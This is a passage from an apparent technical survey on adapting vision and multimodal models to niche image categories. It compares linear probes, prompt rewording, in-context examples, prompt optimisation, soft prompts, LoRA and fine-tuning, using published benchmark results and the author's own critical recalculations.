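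The table gives average accuracy on the species tasks. The counts cover both classes together, so ten examples are only about five per class.

| Labelled examples | DINOv2 (largest) | SigLIP (largest) | CLIP (large) | Gemini Flash 2.0 | Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 62% | 56% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% | 62% | 53% | 50% |
| 30 | 81% | 77% | 72% | 50% | 50% |
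| 100 | 86% | 82% | 78% | 48% | 49% |

The classifiers improved with every increase in labels, while Gemini did best with three examples and fell back to chance with more. Adding labels also helped more than using a bigger vision model. A small SigLIP model scored 78% with 100 examples, while a much larger one at the same image resolution scored 69% with ten.

The language models did better on some other tasks. When judging an animal's health, Gemini scored 67% with no examples and 71% with one, while the vision models had too few labels to train a classifier. SigLIP overtook it with three examples, scoring 73%, and reached 87% with ten.

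Some of the language models' low scores may reflect the prompts more than the models' vision. Qwen2.5-VL scored almost exactly 50% on species, which is what a model would score by giving the same answer to every question. On "gestalt" tasks, which involve abstract judgements such as image quality, it scored 33% without examples. A score that far below chance suggests that it could partly tell the two groups apart but mixed up their labels. Both language models are also old. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that small classifiers use labels well than that current language models cannot do so.

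The best features depended on the question. These are the results with 30 examples:

| Task | DINOv2 (largest) | SigLIP (largest) |
|---|---|---|
| Species | 81% | 77% |
| Age | 82% | 78% |
| Health | 83% | 89% |
| Image quality and similar judgements | 70% | 85% |
| Behaviour | 66% | 85% |
| Context | 74% | 91% |

DINOv2 was better at picking up fine visual differences, and SigLIP was better at recognising things people describe in captions, such as what an animal is doing. This would favour a DINO model for telling live knots from dead ones at a sawmill, but wood defects differ enough from wildlife that it would be worth testing both.

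### How many labels does a linear probe need?

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (Rost, Figlia and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used AQUA20, a dataset of 8,171 underwater photographs in 20 classes. They ran each image through a DINOv3 model with 86 million weights and trained a linear probe on the resulting 768 features. For most label counts, they repeated the experiment 100 times with different random choices of images.

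| Labelled images per class | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 76.1 |
| 13 | 81.8 |
| 34 | 85.4 |
| 144 | 88.5 |
| All 6,559 training images | 91.5 |

Most of the gain came from the first few images per class. Going from 13 to 144 images per class took about seven times as many labels and added 6.7 points. The larger counts are upper limits because some classes have only 20 training images. The best fully trained network in the original study of the dataset, a ConvNeXt, scored 88.9 with all the labels.

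Results varied widely between runs with one labelled image per class, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, compared with 0.4 points with up to 144 images per class. It therefore makes sense to repeat a probe that uses only one or two images per class with different images before judging the model.

The training classes were also very uneven, with 2,200 images labelled "Fish" and 20 labelled "Octopus". Rost and colleagues trained the probe with each class weighted in inverse proportion to its size, so a mistake on one octopus image counted as much as mistakes on 110 fish images.

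Extracting the features took about 17 minutes on a laptop, and training the probe on all the labels took about nine seconds. A new class would need only new labels and another few seconds of training, because the stored features stay the same.

The comparison with ConvNeXt gives DINOv3 an advantage, because DINOv3 was pre-trained on about 1.7 billion images and ConvNeXt started from about 1.3 million ImageNet images. There is only one published ConvNeXt score, with no measure of variation between runs. About 6% of the test images had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, but removing them changed the probe's score by less than 0.1 points. Rost and Figlia sell services based on such models, though the code and features are public.

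AQUA20 is also easier than many niche tasks. Its classes are broad groups such as "Shark" and "Turtle", which are common on the web, and each image is already cropped to one subject. The results show that frozen features work in murky water and poor light, but are little evidence that these features can distinguish one sea slug species from another. A probe also can't locate an animal in a full frame or reject an empty patch of sand.

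### Medical images

The table uses results from Liu and colleagues to compare frozen DINOv3 features with other methods on medical images. For DINOv3, it shows the best score among the model sizes they tested. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Images | Metric | DINOv3, frozen | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 14 labels | AUC | 78.7 | 77.7 (BiomedCLIP, frozen) |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | AUC | 87.1 | 88.3 (BiomedCLIP, frozen) |
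| CT scans, 18 abnormalities | AUC | 79.8 | 73.1 (CT-CLIP) |
| Capsule endoscopy, 11 classes | Macro F1 | 55.1 | 98.0 (VAPCaps, trained for the task) |
| Lymph-node slides, tumour | AUC | 84.0 | 96.5 (UNI, frozen) |

On X-rays, DINOv3 was about as good as BiomedCLIP, despite its general pre-training. On CT it did better than CT-CLIP, but CT-CLIP was pre-trained on only about 50,000 scans. DINOv3 processes one CT slice at a time, and Liu and colleagues combined the slices, typically by averaging their features. If a lesion is visible in only three of 300 slices, those slices make up 1% of the average, so small lesions are probably harder to detect this way than widespread disease.

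DINOv3's clearest failure is on the slides, where it did no better than a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which scored 84.2. UNI, a model pre-trained on pathology images, scored much higher. Liu and colleagues also kept UNI's features frozen and used the same kind of classifier and the same labels, so the problem was DINOv3's features, not the images or labels.

The endoscopy gap is harder to interpret. DINOv3 scored far below VAPCaps but far above several trained networks with macro F1 scores between 15 and 22 in the same comparison. This wide spread suggests that the published results did not all come from the same test conditions.

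A probe that matches another frozen model on X-rays may still perform worse than a fully trained model. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that much smaller models trained in full beat the frozen 6.7-billion-weight DINOv3 by about 3 to 5 AUC points at the higher resolution. Their training sets ranged from about 7,700 to more than 150,000 X-rays, so a clinic with 100 labelled images can't count on the same gain.

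### Microscopy and satellite images

In Liu and colleagues' tests, DINOv3 did worst on electron microscopy, where the task was to trace individual neurons through slices of brain tissue. Its errors were about ten times those of older methods designed for the job. In one of the datasets, a pixel is four nanometres wide, so at full resolution a patch of 16 × 16 pixels is 64 nanometres wide, several times the thickness of a cell membrane. Features at that scale are probably too coarse to show where one neuron ends and the next begins. Frozen features also did badly at outlining tumours in PET scans, in which brightness shows chemical activity more than the shape of organs.

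*AutoRASOR* had more success with electron microscope images because its task is to compare areas by general appearance. Its similarity maps matched human judgement on the examples it shows. A general model can therefore be useful for finding similar-looking material in micrographs even when it can't trace thin boundaries.

Frozen features also score poorly on plankton images. In *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025), a set of nine ecology tasks for frozen features, the best versions of eleven model families scored between 2.1 and 4.2 out of 100 on plankton micrographs, where random guessing scores 2.1. SigLIP 2 scored 4.0. Models trained on images of living things did no better, and there is no published best score to compare with, so the low scores may be due to the dataset or the scoring as much as the features.

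Frozen features have worked much better on satellite images. On GEO-Bench, a collection of satellite tasks, Siméoni and colleagues report an average score of 81.6 for DINOv3 trained on web images and 81.1 for a version trained on satellite images. *DINO Soars* (2026) notes that DINOv3 also beat established satellite models, although it used only red, green and blue while they used every available band. This fits the earlier results for SAM 3, which missed airports when prompted with the name but found them when given an example. The overhead view may affect a model's features less than its ability to recognize objects by name. Results could still differ for tasks that depend on infrared, such as detecting plant stress before it is visible.

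### Species, behaviour and individual animals

SigLIP 2 had the highest average score in Stevens's ecology tests, 43.5 out of 100, compared with 41.7 for DINOv2. As on NeWT, the image-text model did better on behaviour, scoring 73.9 on recognising what mammals are doing in videos, compared with 57.1 for DINOv2. DINOv2 did better on fish traits, 75.2 to 70.7, and slightly better on camera-trap species.

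SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 could not recognise individual beluga whales, scoring 3.6 and 4.5, while a published system for the task scored 66.5. Telling whales apart depends on small marks that general pre-training does little to teach a model to represent, since web captions rarely name individual whales.

SigLIP 2 seems better suited to pets than to belugas. Its largest version was the best image encoder in *From Visual to Multimodal* (2026), which identifies individual cats and dogs. On a dataset of dog faces, it ranked the right dog first 74.8% of the time. This result isn't directly comparable with the beluga one, but dogs vary much more in colour, coat and face shape, and people photograph them far more often.

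### Does a better ImageNet score mean better features?

For years, researchers used ImageNet accuracy to choose models for other tasks. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019) tested 16 networks on 12 datasets and found a correlation of 0.99 between ImageNet accuracy and the accuracy of linear probes on frozen features. This supported the practice, but most of the datasets contained ordinary photographs of things such as food, cars and pets. They also found that some training techniques raised ImageNet accuracy slightly but made the features much worse for other tasks.

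In *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2020), Guo, Codella and colleagues tested learning from a few examples on crop diseases, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays, listed here from most to least similar to everyday photographs. Accuracy generally fell in the same order. In *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt tested models on six practical datasets, including camera-trap and satellite images. On several, models with higher ImageNet scores did not consistently perform better.

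Stevens's tests include newer models and show a weak relation between ImageNet accuracy and ecology scores. Across 46 models, accuracy on ImageNet explained 34% of the variation in the average ecology score. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.55 overall and 0.42 among models above 75% on ImageNet. Stevens concludes that ranking by ImageNet accuracy puts two of these stronger models in the wrong order about 30% of the time. The true share is probably closer to 36%, because the formula Stevens used is exact for a different rank correlation, Kendall's tau.

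Models with the same ImageNet score can perform very differently on niche categories. DINOv2 and AIMv2, another general model, both reach 86.7% on ImageNet, but on identifying dried plant specimens DINOv2 scored 64.3 and AIMv2 scored 48.3.

For newer general models, how unusual an image looks is a less reliable guide to how badly they will do on it. Chest X-rays were the hardest domain for Guo and colleagues, yet DINOv3 now roughly matches BiomedCLIP, a medical model, on them. On colour pathology slides, DINOv3 does much worse than UNI, which provides the best specialist features. Part of the difference is that BiomedCLIP is easier to match than UNI. But the slides also depend on fine differences in cell texture that a model is unlikely to learn from everyday photographs.

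## How much can better prompts recover?

Better prompts usually add a few points of accuracy on niche categories, and occasionally far more when a single word in the prompt was the problem. In a March 2026 comparison on 20 of the Roboflow100-VL datasets, Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.9 mAP with bare class names and 26.4 with the best prompts. On medical images, prompting has barely helped any multimodal language model.

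A written prompt works with any model that accepts text. A linear probe needs the model's features, which companies rarely provide for models like Gemini, and soft prompts need access to the model's internals. Rewording a class name takes a minute. Writing descriptions, collecting example images and running an automatic search take progressively more work.

### Rewording the class name

Parashar and colleagues gained 3.4 points on average by replacing the category names in a CLIP-type model's prompts with more common synonyms. On pathology slides, changing a name can have a much larger and less predictable effect.

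*Is SAM3 ready for pathology segmentation?* (2026) tested SAM 3 on three sets of stained tissue images. NuInsSeg has cell nuclei in a single class, PanNuke has nuclei of five types, and GlaS has glands from the bowel. It prompted the model with the datasets' own specialist terms, then with near-synonyms written by GPT-5.2 (such as "Lining cell" for "Epithelial cell"), and then with the plainest word available. Scores are the mean overlap between predicted and true pixels, out of 100.

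| Text prompt | NuInsSeg | PanNuke | GlaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist terms | 3.00 | 0.26 | 4.13 |
| Synonyms from GPT-5.2 | 9.43 | 4.08 | 9.26 |
| "cell" (or "gland" for GlaS) | 68.15 | 6.22 | 0.08 |

On NuInsSeg, prompting SAM 3 with the word "cell" worked about as well as training it. The prompt reached a Dice score, a related measure of overlap, of 81.1. A version of SAM 3 with small added modules, trained on the full training set, scored 80.1, and a published specialist method scored 81.4. The researchers conclude that SAM 3 needs adaptation for pathology, but their NuInsSeg result is an exception.

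The same prompt, "cell", failed on PanNuke. The researchers attribute this to the dataset's cluttered backgrounds and many tissue types, but the scoring probably contributes too, because it averages over five cell types that the prompt doesn't distinguish. On GlaS, "gland" did worse than the specialist terms, although it is the ordinary English word for the object. Nobody could have guessed these results from the wording, so it is worth trying several names on a few labelled images before giving up on a model.

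### Adding a description

CLIP reduces a whole sentence to one vector, so each added detail moves that vector, even if the detail fits only some images of the category.

*Language as a Label* (Tang and Jacob, 2025) compared three types of prompt on 285 everyday photographs of people sitting, standing, and walking or running. The prompts were a plain label, a short description such as "a person seated on a chair", and a description of body geometry such as "hips and knees bent at right angles".

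| Model | Plain label | Short description | Body geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP 2 | 68.8% | 55.1% | 56.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 71.2% | 52.6% | 62.8% |
| SigLIP | 36.5% | 31.6% | 31.2% |

MetaCLIP 2 got 39 fewer photographs right with the short description, too many to attribute to chance. Tang and Jacob call this "prompt overfitting". A simpler explanation is that the descriptions were narrower than the categories, since people also sit on benches, motorbikes and the ground. Tang and Jacob tried only one wording per class at each level of detail, so their results can't distinguish the effect of length from that of the particular words.

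Detailed prompts did help in one case, when SigLIP had to choose between only two classes, sitting and walking/running. The geometric prompts raised its F1 score for walking/running from 36 to 57 out of 100. But these are everyday categories with common names, so a description adds less for them than it would for "quartzity".

Multimodal language models instead keep each piece of text as a separate token and can draw on all of them while processing the image, so an extra detail doesn't have to blur the others. Robicheaux and colleagues argue for adapting models with instructions that combine text with a few pictures. *DetPO* tested the text part on 20 of their datasets. Adding written instructions to the class names helped all five models, by 1.0 to 3.3 points.

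### Showing example images

The user can also put labelled example images in the request, ahead of the new image. The model turns them into tokens, and its attention layers can use those tokens when processing the new image. This is called in-context learning. The model must already have learned how to use examples during its original training. Some models evidently haven't, as these mAP scores from *DetPO* show:

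| Model | Class names | With instructions | With instructions and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.6 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 7.1 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 10.4 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 10.7 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |

Adding example images to the prompt lowered the scores of all four Qwen models, and the smaller model in each pair dropped more. The researchers suspect that the last stage of training taught these models rigid prompt formats, but they did not test this. Gemini gained 0.9 points, which is weak evidence of a real improvement because the researchers reported no repeated runs for it.

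Two conventional detectors in the comparison, MQ-GLIP and YOLO-E, also accept example images. MQ-GLIP does not benefit from them, but YOLO-E does, although the researchers write that neither does. With images instead of class names, YOLO-E's score rose from 9.2 to 13.2 overall and from 8.1 to 15.2 on industrial datasets. An image may well be a better prompt than a class name for defects with obscure names.

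Adding examples to the prompt helped one model a lot at detecting cells in microscope images. In *In-Context Adaptation of VLMs for Few-Shot Cell Detection in Optical Microscopy*, the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering scored 6 out of 100 without examples, 17 with one, and 21 with three. Six examples brought no further improvement. The ordinary version stayed at 4 or 5, GPT-5 at 7 or 8, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3. Reasoning may help a model compare the examples with different parts of the image, but one model family is weak evidence for that.

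The best result in that study, a score of 30, came from splitting the task between two models. The original Segment Anything Model (SAM) cut out each object, and GPT-4o then named the cut-outs using six examples. The reasoning version of Gemini scored 17, below the ordinary version's 22. These are old models, but the approach is worth trying whenever a model names objects better than it finds them.

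### Marking the image itself

SAM 3 also accepts a point or a box on the image being analysed as a prompt. In the pathology tests, the researchers took the boxes from the true labels, so each one fitted its nucleus or gland perfectly.

| Prompt for SAM 3 | NuInsSeg | PanNuke | GlaS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 16 points | 16.0 | 17.5 | 50.0 |
| One true box | 6.3 | 27.0 | 38.8 |
| A true box for every object | 81.2 | 86.5 | 68.3 |
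| Boxes estimated from one labelled image | 45.1 | 22.3 | 35.0 |

The high scores SAM 3 gets when given a box for every object overstate what it can do in practice, because whoever draws the boxes has already found every nucleus and SAM 3 only has to trace the outlines. The most common number of nuclei in a NuInsSeg image is 28, so drawing the boxes by hand would be slow.

The grid of points falls in the same places on every image, so it does badly on small nuclei, which most of the points miss. The 50.0 on GlaS is higher, but a model that marked the whole image as gland would also score 50 if glands filled half of it.

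The last row shows the realistic setup, in which a separate network compared each new image with one labelled image, marked the areas that looked similar, and drew boxes around them as prompts for SAM 3. On NuInsSeg, this scored 23 points lower than the text prompt "cell". On GlaS, it clearly beat text prompts, none of which reached 10, but the older SAM and SAM 2 scored higher with the rough boxes, at about 50.

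### Letting a program write the prompt

Writing good instructions by hand means guessing which details the model needs. *DetPO* (short for Detection Prompt Optimization) has the model write its own instructions from ten labelled examples per class, and then revise them in response to its mistakes. It handles one class at a time:

1. The program draws green boxes around the labelled objects and asks the model what they have in common. It then shows the model an object from each of the other classes and asks it to sharpen the definition.
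2. The model searches the training images using this definition. The program picks out the worst miss and the worst false alarm.
3. The model compares the missed object with one it found correctly, and broadens the definition to cover both. It then compares a correct detection with the false alarm, and tightens the definition to exclude the mistake.
4. If the new definition lowers the score on the training images, the program goes back to the previous one. Otherwise it repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new definition.
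5. At the end, the program tests five candidate definitions, including the original instructions, on separate validation images and keeps the best.

In one volleyball dataset, the model dropped "black jersey" from a definition in response to a missed player and added "actively jumping" in response to a false alarm.

The program ranks false alarms by the model's confidence s and by how far the box overlaps an object of another class:

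severity = s · max(0.2, overlap)

Suppose a model looking for dead knots puts a box on a live knot, with a confidence of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.8. This error has a severity of 0.72. A box on clean wood with the same confidence has a severity of only 0.18, so the search concentrates on confusion between classes. Ranking errors by severity seems unnecessary, at least with ten examples. Qwen3-VL 30B scored 19.4 with the ranking and 19.6 when the researchers picked errors at random.

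The full method raised Qwen3-VL 30B from 11.9 to 21.6 mAP, but better definitions account for only part of that. The researchers' additional tests allow a rough breakdown:

| Set-up for Qwen3-VL 30B | mAP |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 11.9 |
| Optimised definitions, all classes in one request | 16.0 |
| Optimised definitions, one class per request | 19.4 |
| The same, with every box re-scored | 21.6 |

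In the last step, the program draws each predicted box on the image and asks the model whether the object is inside. The new confidence is p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)), where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities the model gives to each answer. This moves doubtful boxes down the ranking, which raises mAP. Unlike the original instructions, the one-class prompts also require a confidence for each box, so some of the earlier gains may come from better ranking too.

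Gemini 3 Pro's 26.4 also includes re-scoring, which Qwen3-VL 30B did because Google doesn't reveal the probabilities of Gemini's answers. GEPA, a general-purpose prompt optimiser, reached 25.6 with Gemini, and the 0.8-point difference could easily come from the re-scoring. GEPA did much better than DetPO on the industrial datasets, scoring 32.7, while DetPO lowered Gemini's score from 26.2 to 23.3. DetPO raised Gemini's score on documents from 26.7 to 35.7.

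Some of the individual improvements are large. In a wild boar dataset, Qwen3-VL initially labelled nearly all the juveniles and piglets as adults. With optimised prompts and re-scoring, it recognised 63% of the juveniles and 79% of the piglets. Optimisation helped much less with railway fishplates, the metal bars that join rails. Qwen3-VL initially labelled 98% of the sound ones as defective, and after all the optimisation it still recognised at most 12% of them as sound, so an inspector would have to recheck nearly every part.

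The prompt search fails most clearly on medical images, where Qwen3-VL 30B's score fell from 0.7 to 0.2 and Gemini's rose only from 2.6 to 3.9. The search relies on the model's own descriptions and detections, so it has little information to use when the model finds almost nothing.

DetPO needs few labels. Before re-scoring, Qwen3-VL 30B scored 18.9 with three examples per class and 19.4 with ten. It is also fairly stable, with three runs of Qwen3-VL 8B scoring between 15.3 and 15.6. The search took about 11 minutes on an aerial dataset with one class, and the researchers expect the time to grow with the number of classes. Later use also takes more computation, because a mill with ten defect types would need ten requests per board, plus one for each box it re-scores.

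### Soft prompts

A language model turns each piece of text into a vector before processing it. A soft prompt is a handful of extra vectors that don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts these vectors by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed, so it can find inputs that no sentence could produce.

Researchers first used soft prompts with language models in 2021. A year later, CoOp applied them to CLIP by learning the vectors around the class name instead of using a fixed phrase such as "a photo of a". Visual prompt tuning, also from 2022, added learned vectors to the input of an image encoder. A deeper version added them to every layer. Both methods predate the use of multimodal language models as detectors, where the vectors are in one long sequence with an image and a question.

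*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) applies soft prompts to these newer models. The researchers place the vectors S between the image tokens I and the text tokens T, so the model processes [I; S; T]. They train S to minimise the usual loss on ten labelled examples per class. Each vector starts as a copy of the model's vector for a blank space, which should leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged at first.

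The position of the soft prompt's vectors affected accuracy a good deal. On nine datasets, Qwen3-VL 8B averaged 12.4 mAP with the vectors between image and text, 9.6 with them at the front, as is usual in language models, and 8.9 with no soft prompt. Each token in this kind of model can use information only from the tokens before it, so vectors at the front can't use any of the input. Vectors between image and text can use the whole image and pass information from it to the question.

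For each of the 20 datasets, the researchers trained one to three vectors of 4,096 numbers each, an average of 7,168 parameters per dataset. By comparison, LoRA trained 174.6 million parameters at its best setting.

| Domain | Class names | Soft prompt | LoRA, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 6.4 | 9.0 | 20.2 |
| Document | 7.5 | 14.6 | 19.9 |
| Flora and fauna | 25.0 | 27.7 | 28.6 |
| Industrial | 8.2 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
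| Medical | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Sports | 8.6 | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| Other | 9.1 | 14.3 | 9.4 |
| All | 10.8 | 14.2 | 14.2 |

LoRA and soft prompts have equal average scores, but LoRA scored more than twice as high on aerial images, while soft prompts did better on sports. Neither helped much on industrial images. The researchers chose the number of prompt vectors separately for each dataset but used one LoRA setting for all of them, which favours soft prompts.

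### How repeatable is the soft-prompt result?

The 14.2 comes from a single training run per dataset. The researchers estimate that scores vary by 20–28% between runs that differ only in the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. They repeated the training with two more seeds on nine datasets, one of which, a dental set, scores about zero whatever they do. Averaging their scores over the other eight gives a much less impressive picture:

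| Qwen3-VL 8B on eight datasets | Average mAP |
|---|---|
| Class names only | 10.0 |
| Soft prompt, original seed | 14.0 |
| Soft prompt, second seed | 9.8 |
| Soft prompt, third seed | 10.2 |
| LoRA, average over seeds | 12.3 |

With either of the new seeds, the soft prompts were on average no better than plain class names. The original seed may have been lucky, or the researchers may have tuned the other settings to suit it. Retesting the same trained prompt changed its score by at most about half a point, so the variation comes from training. Over the three seeds, soft prompts averaged 11.3, a point below LoRA.

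The gains were more reliable on some datasets than on others. On a wood-defect dataset, Qwen3-VL scored 5.9 with class names and 11.0, 12.4 and 9.4 with the three soft prompts. On a lacrosse dataset, one soft prompt raised the score from 14.2 to 24.1, but the other two lowered it. It is therefore better to train several soft prompts and compare them on labelled images not used for training.

Even that may not be reliable with so few labels. The researchers repeated the method on Gemma-4-12B, holding back some of the ten examples per class to choose the settings. The chosen soft prompts beat class names by an average of 11.0 points on the held-back examples, but by 0.8 points on the test images, where they did worse than class names on three of the eight datasets.

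### Do the models already know enough?

The researchers conclude that current models "already encode much of what specialised domains require". If so, the difficulty with niche categories is mainly finding the right prompt, and some of the evidence supports this. A few learned vectors can't hold a detailed description of every wood defect, so if they nearly double the score on wood, the frozen model must already respond to some of the relevant differences. This fits the earlier case of electric shavers, where a segmenter needed only five example images to label objects it could already outline.

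Text prompts are stronger evidence than soft prompts that better prompts can recover performance. With DetPO's definitions, one class per request, and re-scored boxes, the same frozen Qwen3-VL 8B scored 17.5 without any training, 6.7 points higher than with class names.

The tie with LoRA is weaker support than it looks, because it may only mean that ten examples per class are too few for either method to do much with this model. Adding written instructions also raised the LoRA result from 14.2 to 14.8. Grounding DINO, a different model built for detection, reached 35.7 after fine-tuning on the same examples. Because the models differ, the gap doesn't measure missing knowledge in Qwen3-VL, but it does show that the examples contained far more usable information than prompting extracted.

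The researchers acknowledge that medical images are the main counterexample. No prompt or LoRA setting got Qwen3-VL 8B above 1.0, while the fine-tuned Grounding DINO scored 35.3. The researchers take this to mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. The knowledge could also be present in the image features, but the part of the model that writes the boxes can't use it, as seems to happen with crops. A linear probe on Qwen3-VL's features could help show which explanation is right.

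"Much" is therefore too strong as a general claim. It is reasonable for documents, sports and some wood defects, and unsupported for medical images.

The researchers also tested a method that needs less compute than either soft prompts or a search. They asked Qwen3-VL to describe the target objects in each training image, then had it condense the descriptions into one instruction. Without a soft prompt, this scored 12.2, compared with 11.3 for handwritten instructions and 12.5 for DetPO with all classes in one request. Using a soft prompt while the model wrote the descriptions added only 0.3.

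### Prompting the newest models

The strongest models of late 2026 need less help when class names are familiar words. Roboflow's detection benchmark gives them only the class names, such as "solar panel hot spot", "pill" and "banana tree", and a required output format. Gemini 4 Argon scored 67.0 on ordinary mAP with little reasoning and 68.2 with more, though the images differ from those in the DetPO tests. Because every model gets the same plain prompt, the benchmark doesn't measure how much instructions or examples would add.

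Letting a newer model examine the image in stages can also help. *MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a tool for zooming in, adjusting contrast and laying their own draft over the image. The models then had to write a program that draws the answer, without any training on the task. The 54 tasks include outlining cell nuclei and glands and marking defects on circuit boards. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 65.2 out of 100 across all tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both averaged 60.2.

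All ten models scored 14.0 to 36.4 points higher on the coarse parts of a task than on its pixel-level parts. Tang, Xu and colleagues did not compare different prompts, but the gap suggests that better wording will stop helping at the pixel level. For example, a better definition of a gland may help a model find one but is unlikely to help it trace the edge.

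## How much does fine-tuning recover, with how many labels, and at what cost?

Fine-tuning usually recovers much more accuracy on niche categories than prompting does, and ten labelled examples per class can give about half the gain of using all the labels. Without adaptation, SAM 3 scores 15.2 mAP on Roboflow100-VL. It reaches 36.5 after fine-tuning on ten examples per class and 61.6 after fine-tuning on all the labels. Fine-tuning requires labels and computing time, and it often reduces accuracy on anything outside the new task.

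### Full fine-tuning, partial fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning continues the model's training on the new labels and lets every weight change. For each small batch of images, the program measures the loss, calculates how the loss changes with each weight (the gradient), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Training with AdamW, the usual optimiser, keeps four numbers in memory for each trained weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. The text-prompted version of SAM 3 has about 840 million weights, so at four bytes per number this takes 13.4 GB, not counting the intermediate results for each image.

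Partial fine-tuning freezes part of the network. *MedSAM3* (2025), a medical version of SAM 3, freezes the image and text encoders and trains the rest of the detector on medical images paired with phrases of at most three words. This saves memory and leaves the general features intact. But as with a linear probe, the trained part can't restore a detail that those features lack.

LoRA leaves all the original weights alone and adds a small correction to some of the weight matrices. Where a layer used to multiply its input x by a matrix W with d rows and k columns, it now computes

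h = (W + BA)x

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small, often 8. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B maps those to the layer's d outputs. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

For a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix, full fine-tuning trains 1,048,576 numbers. LoRA with rank 8 trains 8 × (1,024 + 1,024) = 16,384, or 1.6% as many. After training, the user can add the LoRA update BA to the original matrix W once, and the model then runs as fast as before.

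*How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (Kazakov, Javat and Cakir, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and three related methods. With LoRA applied only to the attention layers, rank 8 meant training 4.28 million parameters, about 0.5% of the model. Stored separately, these parameters take about 17 MB, compared with 3.4 GB for a full copy of SAM 3. A company with 20 inspection lines could keep one copy of the model and a 17 MB file for each line.

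These are their Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true outlines, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Images | Untuned | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon, CT | 79.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| Vessels, CT | 22.5 | 59.9 | 61.0 |
| Multiple sclerosis, MRI | 18.1 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
| Materials in photographs | 50.7 | 68.0 | 71.6 |
| Land cover from above | 54.1 | 63.0 | 61.5 |

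LoRA scored highest on four of the five datasets, but its lead on the medical ones is about a point or less. The researchers repeated only the evaluation with different random seeds, not the training, so differences that small may be luck. SAM 3 also received a box around the true object in the medical tests, so those scores measure how well it outlines an object, not whether it can find one.

A higher rank did not reliably help. On the colon scans, LoRA was already close to its best score at rank 1. Another method, HiRA, trained 274 million parameters in the text-prompted model and still scored 66.5 on the photographs of materials, below LoRA's 71.6. LoRA also changed the model differently from full fine-tuning. On the colon scans, 95% of the measured change from full fine-tuning was in the part that draws the outlines, while 98% of LoRA's was in the image encoder. The measurement covers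 only the attention matrices that LoRA can change, but it suggests that different changes to a model can produce similar accuracy.

### Choosing a learning rate and a stopping point

With ten examples per class, a project with six defect types has 60 labelled objects, few enough for a large network to memorise. If it does, the network's score on those objects keeps rising while its score on new images falls. The two main safeguards are a low learning rate and stopping training when the score on new images stops improving.

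AdamW typically moves a weight by up to about the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose the 60 objects are in 40 images, and the program trains on two images at a time and goes through the whole set 40 times, for a total of 800 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight could move by as much as 0.08. Weights in a layer with 1,024 inputs are often around 0.03, so this is enough to overwrite their pre-trained values. At 0.00002, the limit is 0.016. Most weights move much less because their steps partly cancel out.

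To fine-tune SAM 3 on few examples, Carion and colleagues used one-tenth of their normal learning rate and made 40 passes through the data, two images at a time. Researchers also commonly use different learning rates for different parts of the model. In *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection*, Yu, Sha and colleagues (2026) started at 0.0001 for the layers that produce the boxes and 0.00002 for the image and language encoders, which contain most of the general features.

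Researchers decide when to stop training by testing the model on separate validation images as it trains, and they keep the version that scored best. Kazakov and colleagues stopped after five checks in a row without improvement. The validation images need labels too, so a "10-shot" result chosen this way relies on more than ten labelled examples per class.

A small validation set also gives noisy scores. With 60 objects, finding one more raises recall by 1.7 points, so a difference of a point or two between versions means little. The soft prompts for Gemma-4-12B, for example, lost nearly all their validation advantage on the test images.

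### SAM 3 with ten examples and with all labels

The table shows the mAP that Carion and colleagues reported for SAM 3 on Roboflow100-VL, next to the scores that Robicheaux and colleagues reported for LW-DETR, the small detector trained on all the labels.

| Domain | SAM 3, no labels | SAM 3, ten per class | SAM 3, all labels | LW-DETR, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | 24.0 | 35.4 | 56.9 | 55.2 |
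| Document | 12.9 | 35.8 | 64.2 | 59.1 |
| Flora and fauna | 23.9 | 39.6 | 60.1 | 57.0 |
| Industrial | 9.0 | 40.4 | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Medical | 2.6 | 25.7 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Sports | 15.6 | 40.3 | 61.5 | 56.5 |
| Other | 17.0 | 35.0 | 63.8 | 59.9 |
| All | 15.2 | 36.5 | 61.6 | 59.4 |

With ten examples per class, SAM 3 gained 21.3 points, or 46% of the 46.4 points it gained with all the labels. The remaining 25 points probably took over a hundred times as many examples, since the collection averages about 2,400 marked objects per class, including those in the test images.

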